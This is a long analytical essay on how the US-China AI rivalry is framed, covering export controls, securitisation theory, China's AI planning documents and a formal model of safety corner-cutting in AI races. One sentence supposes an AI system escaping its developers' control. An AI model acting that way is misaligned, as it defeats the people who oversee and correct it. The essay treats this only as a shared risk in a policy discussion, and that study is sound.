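The October 2022 controls are the best evidence that a framing can affect policy. A small group of officials who believed that computing power would decide the balance of power got them through, even though Nvidia stood to lose sales, allies were reluctant, and no large American industry had asked for them. The China Initiative was similar, because universities had much to lose and little say. The security framing seems to have had the most influence where those who stood to lose had not yet organised. Its influence fell considerably once Nvidia had direct access to the president.

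## Does a wider frame dilute strategy or turn everything into a security matter?

An official could have used a grand-strategy framing to argue for either side of most of the decisions on chips, state AI laws and Chinese scientists. Critics of widening the frame see this freedom as a defect, because a president who adopts a strategy covering housing, privacy, schools and alliances still doesn't know which one to drop when money or time runs short. Participants convened by Aspen Digital and Chatham House listed many such policies without ranking them.

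Many of these policies need different staff, so running vocational courses doesn't take people away from checking export licences. But the policies do compete for money, time in Congress and the president's attention, and in those respects a wider frame does dilute strategy. The narrow frame has the same problem. An official who wants only to beat China at AI still has to choose between catching chip smugglers, guarding laboratories and getting new models to the armed forces, and wanting to win doesn't settle which should come first. In 2025 American officials used that aim to justify both blocking sales of the H20 chip to China and allowing them.

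### A test for what counts as strategic

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a rule that could do some of this sorting. Jeffrey Ding later wrote the book on diffusion and great powers, and Allan Dafoe co-wrote the survey experiment on the arms-race message. They noticed that officials often call a technology "strategic" when they mean only that it is important, and that interest groups use the word freely because it brings money and attention. Their own definition multiplies three factors:

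Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is how useful something is to the economy or the armed forces. An externality is a cost or benefit to others that a company or a branch of the armed forces ignores when it makes a decision, so that it invests too little or takes too much risk from the nation's point of view. Nationalisation is how far the externality affects one country and not its rivals, and doesn't refer to state ownership here. Basic medical research has large benefits that companies can't capture, but they spread to every country, so it scores low on nationalisation. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry platoons, but most countries can easily make or buy such guns, so it doesn't need special attention from the government.

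Because the factors multiply, strength in one can't easily make up for weakness in another. Ding and Dafoe give no scale, but if each factor ran from 0 to 1, a technology that scored 0.9 on two factors and 0.1 on the third would get about 0.08, less than one that scored 0.5 on all three (0.125).

They also describe three ways such externalities arise. In the cumulative logic, early investment and experience create barriers to entry, as with aircraft engines, where Chinese firms lagged despite state support. In the infrastructure logic, the benefits spill over into many industries, as they did from American railways. In the dependency logic, a country relies on a few suppliers who could cut it off. Germany, for example, made explosives with nitrates from Chile, which produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply, until the British blockade stopped the shipments in the First World War.

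Ding and Dafoe apply the test to chips but not to retraining. The table applies it to both.

| Factor | Advanced chips | Retraining programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | High: weapons and large AI models both depend on them | Fairly high if courses teach people in many industries to use AI; low if few enrol |
| Externality | High, through all three logics | Moderate: employers train too little because a trained worker may leave for a competitor |
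| Nationalisation | High: a few firms make them, and governments can cut off supplies | Fairly high: most trained workers stay in the country |

Chips are clearly strategic, but that does not settle whether to sell them. Ding and Dafoe use the example of chipmaking machines. American firms had about half the world market, so a ban on sales to China would exploit China's dependency. But these firms stay ahead partly by selling as much as they can worldwide, and European and Japanese competitors could take the lost customers. The test helps to explain the similar dispute over Nvidia's sales but can't resolve it. Supporters of a ban relied on the dependency logic, while Jensen Huang could appeal to the cumulative one.

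Retraining scores higher than a China hawk might expect, which fits Ding's view that a broad base of skills decided earlier contests. But the score depends on the programme. Courses that teach hospital staff and small manufacturers to fit AI to their work could raise productivity in many places. A course that helps a redundant call-centre worker become a gardener would score close to zero, though it might still be excellent because she needs a job. Ding and Dafoe designed the test mainly for a great power that wants to grow stronger relative to its rivals. It can rank ways of doing that, but it doesn't count things a country wants for their own sake.

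They also warn against treating a high score as a reason for a subsidy. Governments that pick industries often overspend, attract firms looking for favours and crowd out private investment, which can do more harm than the original problem.

The main historical case is American policy towards Japan in the 1980s. In 1986 the American government declared the whole machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and elsewhere. Many of the tools were standard models, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were making America less dependent on Japan. The real weakness was in a few specialised machines, such as grinders for ceramics. Meanwhile the Pentagon, which judged technologies by their importance to weapons, overlooked its dependence on Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets. When Avtex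 announced in November 1988 that it was closing, officials had to negotiate a deal to keep it open.

The Avtex case shows that a narrow military view doesn't guarantee good priorities either. Ding and Dafoe present these cases as illustrations and concede they can't prove that their test would have made America richer or stronger.

### The 1990s argument over widening security

Critics also fear that once officials use the contest with China to justify education policy or privacy law, they will start to treat those subjects as security matters. The same worry ran through the debate Wæver joined at the end of the Cold War, much of it about the environment. In "Redefining Security", Jessica Tuchman Mathews argued that national security should include resources and environmental damage. In *Reading Old Magazines* (2009), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank,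 traced the ideas behind one of its own programmes to this literature.

Daniel Deudney, then at Princeton, replied in 1990, and in a shorter article the next year, that war and environmental damage have little in common. He pointed out that disease and accidents also kill people, and nobody calls them threats to security. Armies do harm on purpose, while pollution is mostly a side effect, and the polluter and the victim often live in the same country. Armies are also secretive and hierarchical, whereas protecting the environment requires farmers, builders and nearly everybody else to change what they do.

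Deudney understood why environmental campaigners wanted to use the word "security", since people make sacrifices in wartime. But he thought the urgency would fade, and that crash programmes tend to be bad. His example was the American response to the energy crisis of the 1970s, which produced a failed synthetic fuels scheme and very complicated price controls. He also worried about blame, because Americans who saw deforestation as a national security threat might care more about Brazil's forests than about the damage they had done to their own.

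In 1991 the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that security studies should keep to the threat, use and control of military force. He thought that adding pollution, disease and recessions would destroy the field's coherence and make those problems harder to solve. Wæver, who favoured moving issues out of security and back into ordinary politics, worried more about the powers officials would gain by calling an issue a security matter.

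Their arguments apply to some parts of the AI rivalry much better than others. The Chinese army is preparing to use AI against possible enemies, so cyberattacks, military chips and theft from laboratories fit even a narrow definition of security. But a clerk in Ohio who loses her job to software made in California is not the victim of an attack. Helping her is a job for colleges, employers and local government, which don't work like an army. Deudney's point about blame also applies. If politicians describe her job loss as part of the contest with China, she may resent Chinese companies more than the employer who replaced her.

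A security label may not help. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?*, the scholar Levy argued that calling global warming a security issue would not change the analysis or the remedy, and might draw more attention to the costs of acting. He suggested that America handled ozone depletion well in the late 1980s partly because people saw it as a "public health and chemical hazard problem".

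### How the list of threats keeps growing

Drezner (2024), in *How Everything Became National Security and National Security Became Everything*, describes the widening since then as a ratchet, because officials add new threats to the list but rarely remove old ones. In the full essay (Foreign Affairs, 2024), he notes that the National Security Act of 1947 never defined "national security". The 2022 National Security Strategy included a promise to work "across entire food systems". Russia is one of the few threats that officials ever removed from the list, and they later had to put it back.

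Officials have good reasons to call issues security matters. Voters rarely punish a government for exaggerating a threat, but they remember threats it dismissed. In 2018 the Trump administration disbanded the National Security Council's office for pandemics, two years before COVID-19 arrived. Agencies want their subjects to stay on the list of security issues because it protects their budgets, and the Pentagon has far more money than the State Department. Drezner concludes that "if everything is defined as national security, nothing is a national security priority".

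Economic policy has moved the same way. Farrell and Newman's *The New Economic Security State* (2023) recounts how Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a major speech on economics that April and called the neglect of economic dependencies "really perilous". *The Securitization of Everything* (2026), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, complains that trade, industry and infrastructure used to have their own departments, laws and political supporters but are now all discussed in terms of national security, although some of the threats are real. The Trump administration's national security strategy of December 2025 claims to define American interests more narrowly. MacKenzie's *2025 National Security Strategy: He Who Defends Everything Defends Nothing* (2026), written for the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, is sceptical of that claim.

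But security language does not have to bring emergency powers. After Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which paid for science and language teaching and lent money to students. Borrowers had to sign a statement that they did not believe in overthrowing the government by force. Some universities refused to take part, and in 1962 Congress repealed the requirement and kept the loans. The security justification had distorted an education programme, as critics of widening would expect, but Congress could correct it by passing another law. An emergency is harder to undo, as Congress found in 2019 when it voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the southern border and he vetoed the resolution.

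Campaigners accept these risks because they expect the label to bring money. Drezner gives one case where it seems to have done so. American officials called HIV/AIDS a security threat, perhaps with some exaggeration, and this helped fund the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, which has saved millions of lives. Think Global Health, a publication of the Council on Foreign Relations, replies that the programme also had humanitarian purposes, and that decades of calling pandemics a security priority still left the United States badly unprepared for COVID-19. A campaigner who attaches privacy law or housing to the contest with China therefore can't count on much in return.

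### Private programmes in public language

A wide frame makes it easy for any group to present its own programme as a matter of competitiveness. A property developer, a teachers' union and a cloud company could each argue that America will fall behind China without its help. Drezner thinks this happens across the political spectrum, and that the National Security Strategy has become little more than a way to mention every agency.

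A narrow security frame attracts fewer interest groups, but each has more to gain, as the companies that sell chips and AI models have shown. Their claims can also be harder to check, because outsiders can't easily test what the Chinese army will do with a particular model, whereas economists can measure whether new housing lowers rents. A wide frame gives rival groups a reason to challenge one another's evidence, although they may prefer to trade favours so that each gets something.

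Removing lobbyists wouldn't stop officials from misjudging what is strategic. Ding and Dafoe found that the machine-tool industry was poorly placed to lobby because it had many small firms, and that officials protected it mainly out of sincere concern for national defence. The officials were wrong about which tools mattered and needed a better way to tell.

### Whether governments can follow a grand strategy

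The most basic objection is that grand strategy may not exist outside books. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Richard Betts (2000), a political scientist at Columbia University, answered ten arguments against the possibility of effective military strategy but still concluded that any particular strategy has weak prospects of success. Grand strategy, which coordinates far more than armies, should be harder still. White (2020), in *What Makes Strategy Grand?*, quotes Betts saying in an interview about his later article "The Grandiosity of Grand Strategy" that leaders often guess what a policy will cost. Betts also said that leaders are more likely to succeed if they take big risks and go around the bureaucracy, as Nixon and Kissinger did.

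If coherence depends on a few people working in secret, a wider strategy gives those people control over more subjects. That is a problem for people who want both a wide strategy and ordinary politics. The chip controls of October 2022 were unusually coherent, and a small group of officials designed them.

Drezner, Ronald Krebs and Randall Schweller went further in "The End of Grand Strategy" (2020), arguing that political polarisation, populism and distrust of experts had made a lasting grand strategy unworkable, and that Washington should leave more decisions to people with local knowledge. Gavin and Steinberg replied in *Foreign Policy Needs a Road Map* (2020) that somebody still has to choose between conflicting aims. If one official thinks America is safer when small countries can choose their alliances, and another thinks it should respect the great powers' spheres of influence, a regional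 commander can't settle the matter for them. Similarly, a licensing officer reviewing an application to sell H200 chips to Tencent can measure the chip's speed, but she can't decide whether her government wants China to depend on American chips or go without them.

In their answer, Drezner and his co-authors didn't deny that strategy would be useful, but they said that White House documents usually avoid choosing between goals and that following a grand strategy can be worse than having none. Their example was the strategy adopted after the September 2001 attacks, which led to the war in Iraq. They recommended taking small steps and learning from mistakes.

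Supporters and sceptics of grand strategy both cite Franklin Roosevelt in their favour. Drezner and his co-authors describe him as a "juggler" who improvised in response to events. *Why Grand Strategy Still Matters in a World of Chaos*, a National Interest reply to an earlier critique by Krebs and David Edelstein, also calls him a juggler, but says he worked around a few fixed principles, such as defeating Germany first. The two accounts are compatible, so much of the dispute is about what "grand strategy" means. *What Is Grand Strategy?* (2018) distinguishes a process of planning or decision-making from a blueprint for future policy. The sceptics make a good case against official plans but a weaker one against a few shared principles, though such principles are also harder to test. The National Interest article even counts Edelstein and Krebs's preference for a restrained foreign policy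 as a grand strategy, and by that definition almost any government with consistent preferences would have one.

Washington's reversals on chips support the sceptics, but they count against the narrow security framing as much as the wide one. Officials seldom changed the rules because of evidence about how well they worked, so the reversals were not the learning by trial and error that Drezner and his co-authors recommend.

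### Slow policies and fast technology

If AI advances as fast as believers in a decisive advantage expect, many domestic policies will take effect too late. A change to school teaching this year would take about ten years to affect the workforce. Housing, power lines and trust between allies also take a long time to build. Someone who expects AI to do most office work by 2029 has little reason to put scarce political effort into any of them.

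The uncertainty about pace weakens this objection. Suppose a retraining programme takes four years to pay off, and there is a 30 per cent chance that AI makes it useless before then. It is still worth doing if the benefit would be more than about 1.4 times the cost. If the chance were 90 per cent, the benefit would have to be ten times the cost, which few programmes could manage. People who disagree about retraining may disagree only about how fast AI will change.

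Not all security measures are quick. Export controls take a year or two to have an effect, and The National Interest article points out that some military equipment takes decades to buy. Some wider policies are faster. Within months, a government can issue more visas to AI researchers or give hospitals money to repair their networks.

Drezner suggests sorting threats by how soon they will matter, and in 2024 he put AI among the medium-term ones. Putting all of AI in one category now looks too simple. By 2026 AI models could complete simulated attacks on company networks, so defending against such attacks is urgent, while the effects on jobs may take years to become clear. A government that sorted these problems separately could prioritise cyber defence this year without cancelling its work on the slower ones.

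### Discipline in a wide frame

To answer these objections, a government would have to state which aims it values for their own sake. Congress could then, for example, vote for cheaper housing without mentioning China. When somebody claims that a policy will help in the contest, officials could apply Ding and Dafoe's test and also consider the policy's cost and how long it takes to work, which the test leaves out.

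No formula can rank the aims themselves. Whether to spend the next billion dollars on missile defence or on towns that have lost their main employer depends on what people value, and legislators usually settle such questions by compromise. Gavin and Steinberg defend grand strategy partly because a public statement of aims gives Congress and voters something definite to argue about.

Drezner proposes an annual public scorecard that ranks threats by their current importance. This would force officials to say what matters less, which they avoid doing. Think Global Health doubts that the two parties could agree on such a list, and every agency responsible for a low-ranked threat would fight the ranking. Rankings can also be wrong. In January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson gave a speech that left Korea outside the U.S. "defense perimeter." Less than six months later, North Korea invaded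 the South, and President Truman sent 300,000 troops. A scorecard would help with budgets, but a government could not treat it as a promise about what it would defend.

Congress should set limits on emergency powers before anyone uses them. It could give each measure an expiry date, require a vote to renew it, and make officials publish the threat they are responding to and the conditions that would end the emergency. Where officials may skip public comment beforehand, as they did with the January 2026 chip rule, Congress could require a comment period afterwards. Floyd says that officials must stop when the threat has gone, but they should not be the only judges of whether it has.

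A strategy with these limits would cover fewer subjects than many of its supporters want. Much of domestic policy would stay with the congressional committees that already handle it, and campaigners for retraining or privacy would have to win their arguments without citing competition with China. If they can't, they depend on the security framing as much as the companies they criticise.

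## How does China frame the competition?

China's leaders deliberately combine security with economic and social policy, which Deudney and Walt wanted to keep separate. Since 2017 they have presented AI as a way to raise living standards, govern society, strengthen the army and resist foreign pressure, often in a single document. Their planning documents are better evidence than their speeches to foreign audiences, because Beijing uses the plans to direct its own officials.

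### From the 2017 plan to the current five-year plan

The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by China's State Council, first described AI as "a new focus of international competition". It observed that the major developed countries were already using AI strategies to become more competitive and protect their national security, and concluded that China had to seize the initiative. It then discussed the slowing economy and the needs of an ageing population. Even its passage on public services had a security purpose, since it expected AI to detect changes in what groups of people think and feel, and so help maintain social stability.

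But the goals were mostly industrial. The only numerical goals were for the core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The State Council also admitted that China lacked original theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. This was five years before the American chip controls, so the wish for better Chinese chips can't have begun with them.

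In August 2025 the State Council set targets for AI use in its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the founding document of the AI Plus programme. The council called for "smart terminal devices" and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030, but it did not define the rate. Its list of devices includes AI-equipped phones and internet-connected cars, so China might get much of the way to these targets as people replace their old phones. The rest of the document covers farming, schools, care for the elderly and help for workers whose jobs are at risk. It does not mention the United States, and it gives national security little more than a clause in a paragraph about public safety. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post noted that the document also does not call for pursuing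 AGI.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the national legislature passed in March 2026, is darker in tone. According to the translation in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, Chinese leaders believe that "major-country rivalry is growing more intricate and intense than ever". They want China to rely on its own technology, build a computing industry it controls and explore "pathways towards general AI", a goal missing from the AI Plus document. But economic development remains their "central task", and they worry that Chinese consumers buy too little of what Chinese factories produce. One of their six core principles is "ensuring both development and security", which they say depend on each other.

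The plan also promises "extraordinary measures" for AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The Copenhagen School uses almost the same phrase for what a government does once it has securitised an issue. Here it seems to mean money, talent and priority, which any government might give a favoured industry. The resemblance is still awkward for the theory, because Wæver and his colleagues assumed that leaders securitise an issue to escape ordinary political rules, and the Communist Party can set most rules aside without declaring an emergency.

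Chinese leaders talk mainly about cooperation when they address foreign audiences. In July 2025 Washington published its AI Action Plan under a quotation from Trump demanding "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Days later Beijing released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which promised help for developing countries and a larger role for the United Nations. Xi was still promoting AI cooperation in November 2026, shortly before he was due to meet Trump in Shenzhen. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, Emmie Hine attributes this language to a mixture of real belief and diplomacy. She adds that the humanity Beijing offers to serve doesn't seem to include its domestic critics or the Uyghurs, whom it uses AI to watch and detain.

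### A security message for officials and firms at home

Jinghan Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, applied the Copenhagen School's theory of securitisation to official Chinese writing about AI. He argued that the central government was presenting AI as a security issue to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about China's technological weakness, the Party's concern for its own survival, and growing tension with other great powers made this easier.

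Beijing needs to persuade these groups because it can't carry out its plans alone. *Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) describes local governments as pivotal in implementing AI policy and experimenting with it. Mayors receive many instructions from Beijing and can't give them all equal attention. If Beijing presents AI as a matter of national survival, mayors have a reason to put it ahead of other projects, and state-owned banks have a reason to lend to local data centres.

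Beijing raises the alarm about AI competition to get officials and companies working in the same direction. This is nearly the reverse of the American pattern, in which companies have often raised the alarm to persuade officials to regulate them less. It is hard to tell whether Chinese officials and companies accept the message, because few people in China can safely disagree. A local official who builds an AI park may believe in the threat, or he may want a promotion.

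Zeng warned that the message could harm China's AI industry by making policy inward-looking and nationalistic. Later events fit this warning fairly well, since Beijing has turned away Nvidia chips that Chinese laboratories needed.

*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes two fears that Chinese officials had when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They worried about falling behind America, and they worried that a chatbot could spread ideas that weakened the Party. They responded to the second fear with rules, issued in 2023, that require companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public to keep the output in line with "core socialist values". Services that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment. In the theory's terms, the referent object of these rules is the Party's rule at home. An American who hears that Beijing treats AI as a security matter may therefore think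 of weapons, when the officials concerned are thinking about what a chatbot tells students about Tiananmen Square.

### The word *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure what it means in official writing about AI. They collected laws, executive orders and strategy documents from the European Union, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025. For each jurisdiction, they used a computer program to build a network linking terms that often appeared in the same 15-word window.

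They used the networks in two ways. To find the central concern of each government, they looked for the terms with the most connections. To find out what "safety" or *anquan* meant in practice, they looked for its closest companions, using a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows containing term x, and p(x, y) is the share containing both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they never appear apart.

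| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected term | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* |
| Closest companion of "safety" or *anquan* | Health | Robustness | Stability |
| NPMI score of that pair | 0.517 | 0.383 | 0.242 |
| Windows that contain the companion | 975 | 15 | 135 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things. In their reading, the EU certifies AI as a product, American agencies manage it as a system that may fail, and China controls it as part of the system that maintains social order. They found that *anquan* was the only term linking the technical vocabulary of models and data to the political vocabulary of society and governance. The most influential terms in the Chinese network, meaning those linked to other well-connected terms, concerned generated content and its labelling. This finding supports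 Zeng's point that Beijing worries a good deal about what AI tells Chinese people.

The conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. If the window moves one word at a time, each use of a word falls inside about 15 windows. The counts in the last row therefore suggest that "robustness" appeared only once in the American texts and the Chinese word for stability about nine times, so one document could account for either result. NPMI also tends to give higher scores to rare words. The result for *anquan* partly reflects the Chinese language, since an official who means only the prevention of accidents has to use a word that also means security. The English translators of the AI Plus document had to choose between these meanings case by case.

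Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts describe an ideal and may not match what officials do, and that their documents come from a short period. Trump revoked one of the American documents, Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025. Guo and Zhang studied how governments regulate AI at home, so they go further than their evidence allows when they argue that the two governments aren't competing over the same object and that this undermines explanations based on rivalry. Two countries with quite different rules for chatbots can still compete for the same chips. The study is therefore useful evidence of what Beijing wants from AI inside China, but offers little evidence of how it sees the United States.

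### Evidence that development comes first

Chinese companies' behaviour gives some support to the development reading. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the House Select Committee on the CCP in written testimony in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole were running several races at once. They were pursuing cheaper models, wider adoption and the use of AI in machines, though DeepSeek and Alibaba also talked about building AGI. Alibaba gives away models that anyone can build on, and ByteDance has sought a mass audience for its chatbot. Anyone designing a single campaign for superintelligence would be unlikely to spread their effort like this.

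But Chan attributes the companies' choices partly to a shortage of computing power and capital, as well as to Beijing's priorities. A laboratory without the resources for the largest training runs has good reason to make small models efficient, even if it would build larger ones with Nvidia's best chips. Its current strategy therefore reflects its constraints and is only weak evidence of what it or the government wants.

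Beijing's rationing of H200 imports is more revealing, because China could have bought more of the chips. A government that expected the most capable model to decide the contest within a few years would probably have taken every chip it could get. China's leaders seem to be planning for a longer contest, in which controlling their own supply matters more than a faster start. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* likewise describes an aggressive push to move nearly every major part of the chip supply chain into China. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Beijing let companies keep American chips outside the mainland, where they could still use them to train models.

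This preference for self-reliance does not fit either reading neatly. It supports Chinese industry, but its main purpose is to protect the country from a hostile supplier. Sun Chenghao, who studies international relations at Tsinghua University, says in The Carter Center's interview *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao* that Chinese leaders tried for decades to avoid conflict so that they could modernise. He says Trump's first trade war and the technology restrictions convinced many of them that "competition is here, whether China likes it or not". They now stress resilience and endurance, but still avoid making "strategic competition" the official name for the relationship because they fear this would push it towards a zero-sum confrontation.

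Sun was at a university in Beijing, explaining Chinese policy to an American audience, and his account flatters his government. The timing he gives is also a little too convenient, since the 2017 plan came out before the trade war and already used the language of competition. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists, notes that China's official ambitions in high technology go back decades.

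### Evidence that Beijing sees a security contest

China's military leaders have said publicly that they want AI for war. They call the coming form of conflict "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps to find targets, direct swarms of drones and speed up commanders' decisions. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government wrote that such warfare was on the horizon. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) found that Chinese writing on the subject showed considerable admiration for America's lead and focused more on catching up than on overtaking. That makes the doctrine look less like a plan for world domination. It could still endanger Taiwan, because an army that has only caught up could be much stronger than it is now.

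Civil-military fusion, the policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces, is harder to assess. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council called for the two sides to share results and to build and use facilities together. It listed this under the principle "open-source and open", next to a call for companies and universities to share their work. Xi took charge of a new commission on fusion that year. Officials have since largely dropped the phrase "civil-military fusion", which had alarmed foreign governments, but the current five-year plan has a chapter on "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities" in its part on the armed forces. This is good evidence of what Beijing wants, but Chinese ministries and companies also guard their own interests, so it doesn't show how much technology reaches the armed forces.

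Beijing has copied Washington's methods in its controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 China's Commerce Ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Washington had long claimed similar authority over foreign products made with American technology. The ministry said it would review applications involving advanced chips, or AI with potential military uses, case by case. It justified the measure on national security grounds, then postponed it weeks later as part of the trade truce. Hine notes that China had already eased earlier rare-earth restrictions in a deal that let Nvidia resume H20 sales.

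Beijing's decision in April 2026 to block Meta's purchase of Manus is probably the clearest case of China putting control of technology and talent ahead of development. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, and has no obvious military importance. Its Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore the year before, but Beijing still claimed the right to decide who could own it, much as American officials apply chip controls to Chinese companies' branches abroad. The decision hurt China's development because founders and investors now know that moving abroad may not let them sell to an American buyer.

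### How the two framings feed each other

The security dilemma between the two countries over AI goes back at least to 2017. Each could see the other's actions as a threat even if neither was lying or planning an attack. That year, the State Council cited other countries' AI strategies as a reason for China to have its own plan, and American defence firms then cited the Chinese plan as evidence of a threat. When Washington restricted chip exports in 2022, Beijing spent more on replacing the chips, which Americans could take as proof that China was preparing for a long conflict.

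AI makes the security dilemma worse because the same model can serve a factory and an army. Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), adds that the difficulty also depends on how far a country's private companies have to serve the state's aims and how closely its civilian and military industries are linked. For example, a Chinese company might build a system that plans supermarket deliveries, and foreign analysts can see that it would also help an army move fuel and ammunition. If the state can order the company to hand it over, and the army already shares laboratories with the company's suppliers, the analysts can infer very little about how the system will be used from the company's own peaceful intentions.

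Kot uses civil-military fusion to explain how American export policy changed. From the 1990s, Washington approved sales of dual-use goods for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese army. As Xi drew companies and the armed forces closer to the state, American officials found it harder to trust this distinction. They eventually abandoned it for advanced computing and restricted sales to the whole country. Civil-military fusion therefore looks partly self-defeating. Beijing wanted to give its army easier access to civilian technology, but its companies lost access to American chips as a result.

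Kot warns that a single case can't establish a general theory. Doubt about end uses explains why tight controls seemed reasonable to American officials, but not why they later relaxed them. Washington approved H200 sales to Chinese companies even though those companies were no easier to tell apart from the army in 2026 than in 2022.

China also can't be sure that an American model released as an office assistant won't be put to military use, because American AI companies sell to the Pentagon and some of their leaders have urged Washington to win an "AI war". Chinese analysts might also read *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It treats China's open models and its use of AI in factories and logistics as parts of a contest that "will shape the global balance of power for decades". People who doubt that the competition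 is a security contest cite largely the same activities as signs of peaceful development. The commission may be right that these activities add to Chinese power, but if factory robots count as a threat, China has no way to grow richer with AI that would reassure Washington.

Governments can reduce this kind of doubt slightly. Beijing could publish clear rules on when a company must help the army, or let foreign customers inspect data centres that use imported chips. It has shown little interest in either, and the Party's claim to lead every part of society makes any such promise hard to believe.

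### Who stretches the meaning of security

Chinese officials regularly respond to American chip controls by complaining that Washington overstretches the concept of national security to hold back China's economy. The complaint has some merit, because Washington first justified the controls by the Chinese army's use of chips, but they now reach companies with no military customers. An analyst whom Kot quotes expected the economic damage from the 2022 controls to be "well out of proportion to Washington's cited military and intelligence concerns". Drezner and other American critics have made similar complaints about their own government.

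Beijing defines national security at least as broadly as Washington does. In 2014 Xi introduced a "holistic" view of national security that covered 11 fields, including culture, the environment and natural resources, and officials have added more since. This breadth lets the government treat almost any foreign chip, film or takeover bid as a threat. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, it presented no public proof, and the accusation also suited officials who wanted companies to buy from Huawei.

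American controls are easier to challenge than Chinese ones. Nvidia fought them in public and won a reversal, and Congress published licensing records that embarrassed the administration. A Chinese company can lobby in private, but openly campaigning against a decision the Party had justified by national security would be very risky. This matters for Beijing's complaint because outsiders can see some of the evidence and arguments behind American controls but usually have to infer the reasons for Chinese ones. In a security dilemma, they are likely to assume the worst.

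## Does the security framing prevent cooperation with China on AI risk?

Two governments that assume the worst about each other may fail to cooperate even against shared dangers, such as an AI system that escapes its developers' control or helps a terrorist group make a biological weapon. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning of this kind in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They feared that either a real AI race or the story of one would lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. They saw some basis for the story, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had just announced its goal of global leadership in AI. But they thought people could describe the same rush to develop AI in ways that encouraged collaboration.

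A story about a race can have these effects even if nobody is racing, because it can set off a security dilemma between laboratories. If the head of a Chinese laboratory reads that American companies are hurrying, she can't look inside them to check, so she shortens her safety tests. When Chinese models then arrive sooner, the Americans shorten theirs.

Race language can also make cooperation politically difficult. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when Washington published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. These anecdotes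 show that supporting cooperation can draw political opposition, but not that any laboratory cut corners. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a newer set of essays from Cambridge University, whose contributors also say that the race framing can become self-fulfilling and narrow political choices. The essays restate this argument more than they test it.

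### Two laboratories and the price of losing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already worked out the corner-cutting part of the argument mathematically. (They thank Ó hÉigeartaigh for helpful discussions, so the two papers are not independent.) In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

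The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everybody. A team's payoffs are:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The team wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| Another team wins and its AI is safe | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, which is roughly the view of someone who says the free world's survival depends on beating China.

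Suppose that no team knows how capable it is or how capable the others are. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build powerful AI. The teams then settle at a safety level from which none of them can gain by changing course alone. With *n* teams, that level is

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more.

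With one American and one Chinese laboratory, *μ* set at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the formula gives 1, so both choose complete safety and each wins half the time. If the American laboratory cut its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 51 per cent. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it would gain 0.005. But about half the time it would win with an AI that had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The expected loss from that is also 0.005, which cancels the gain, so the laboratory has no reason to make the cut.

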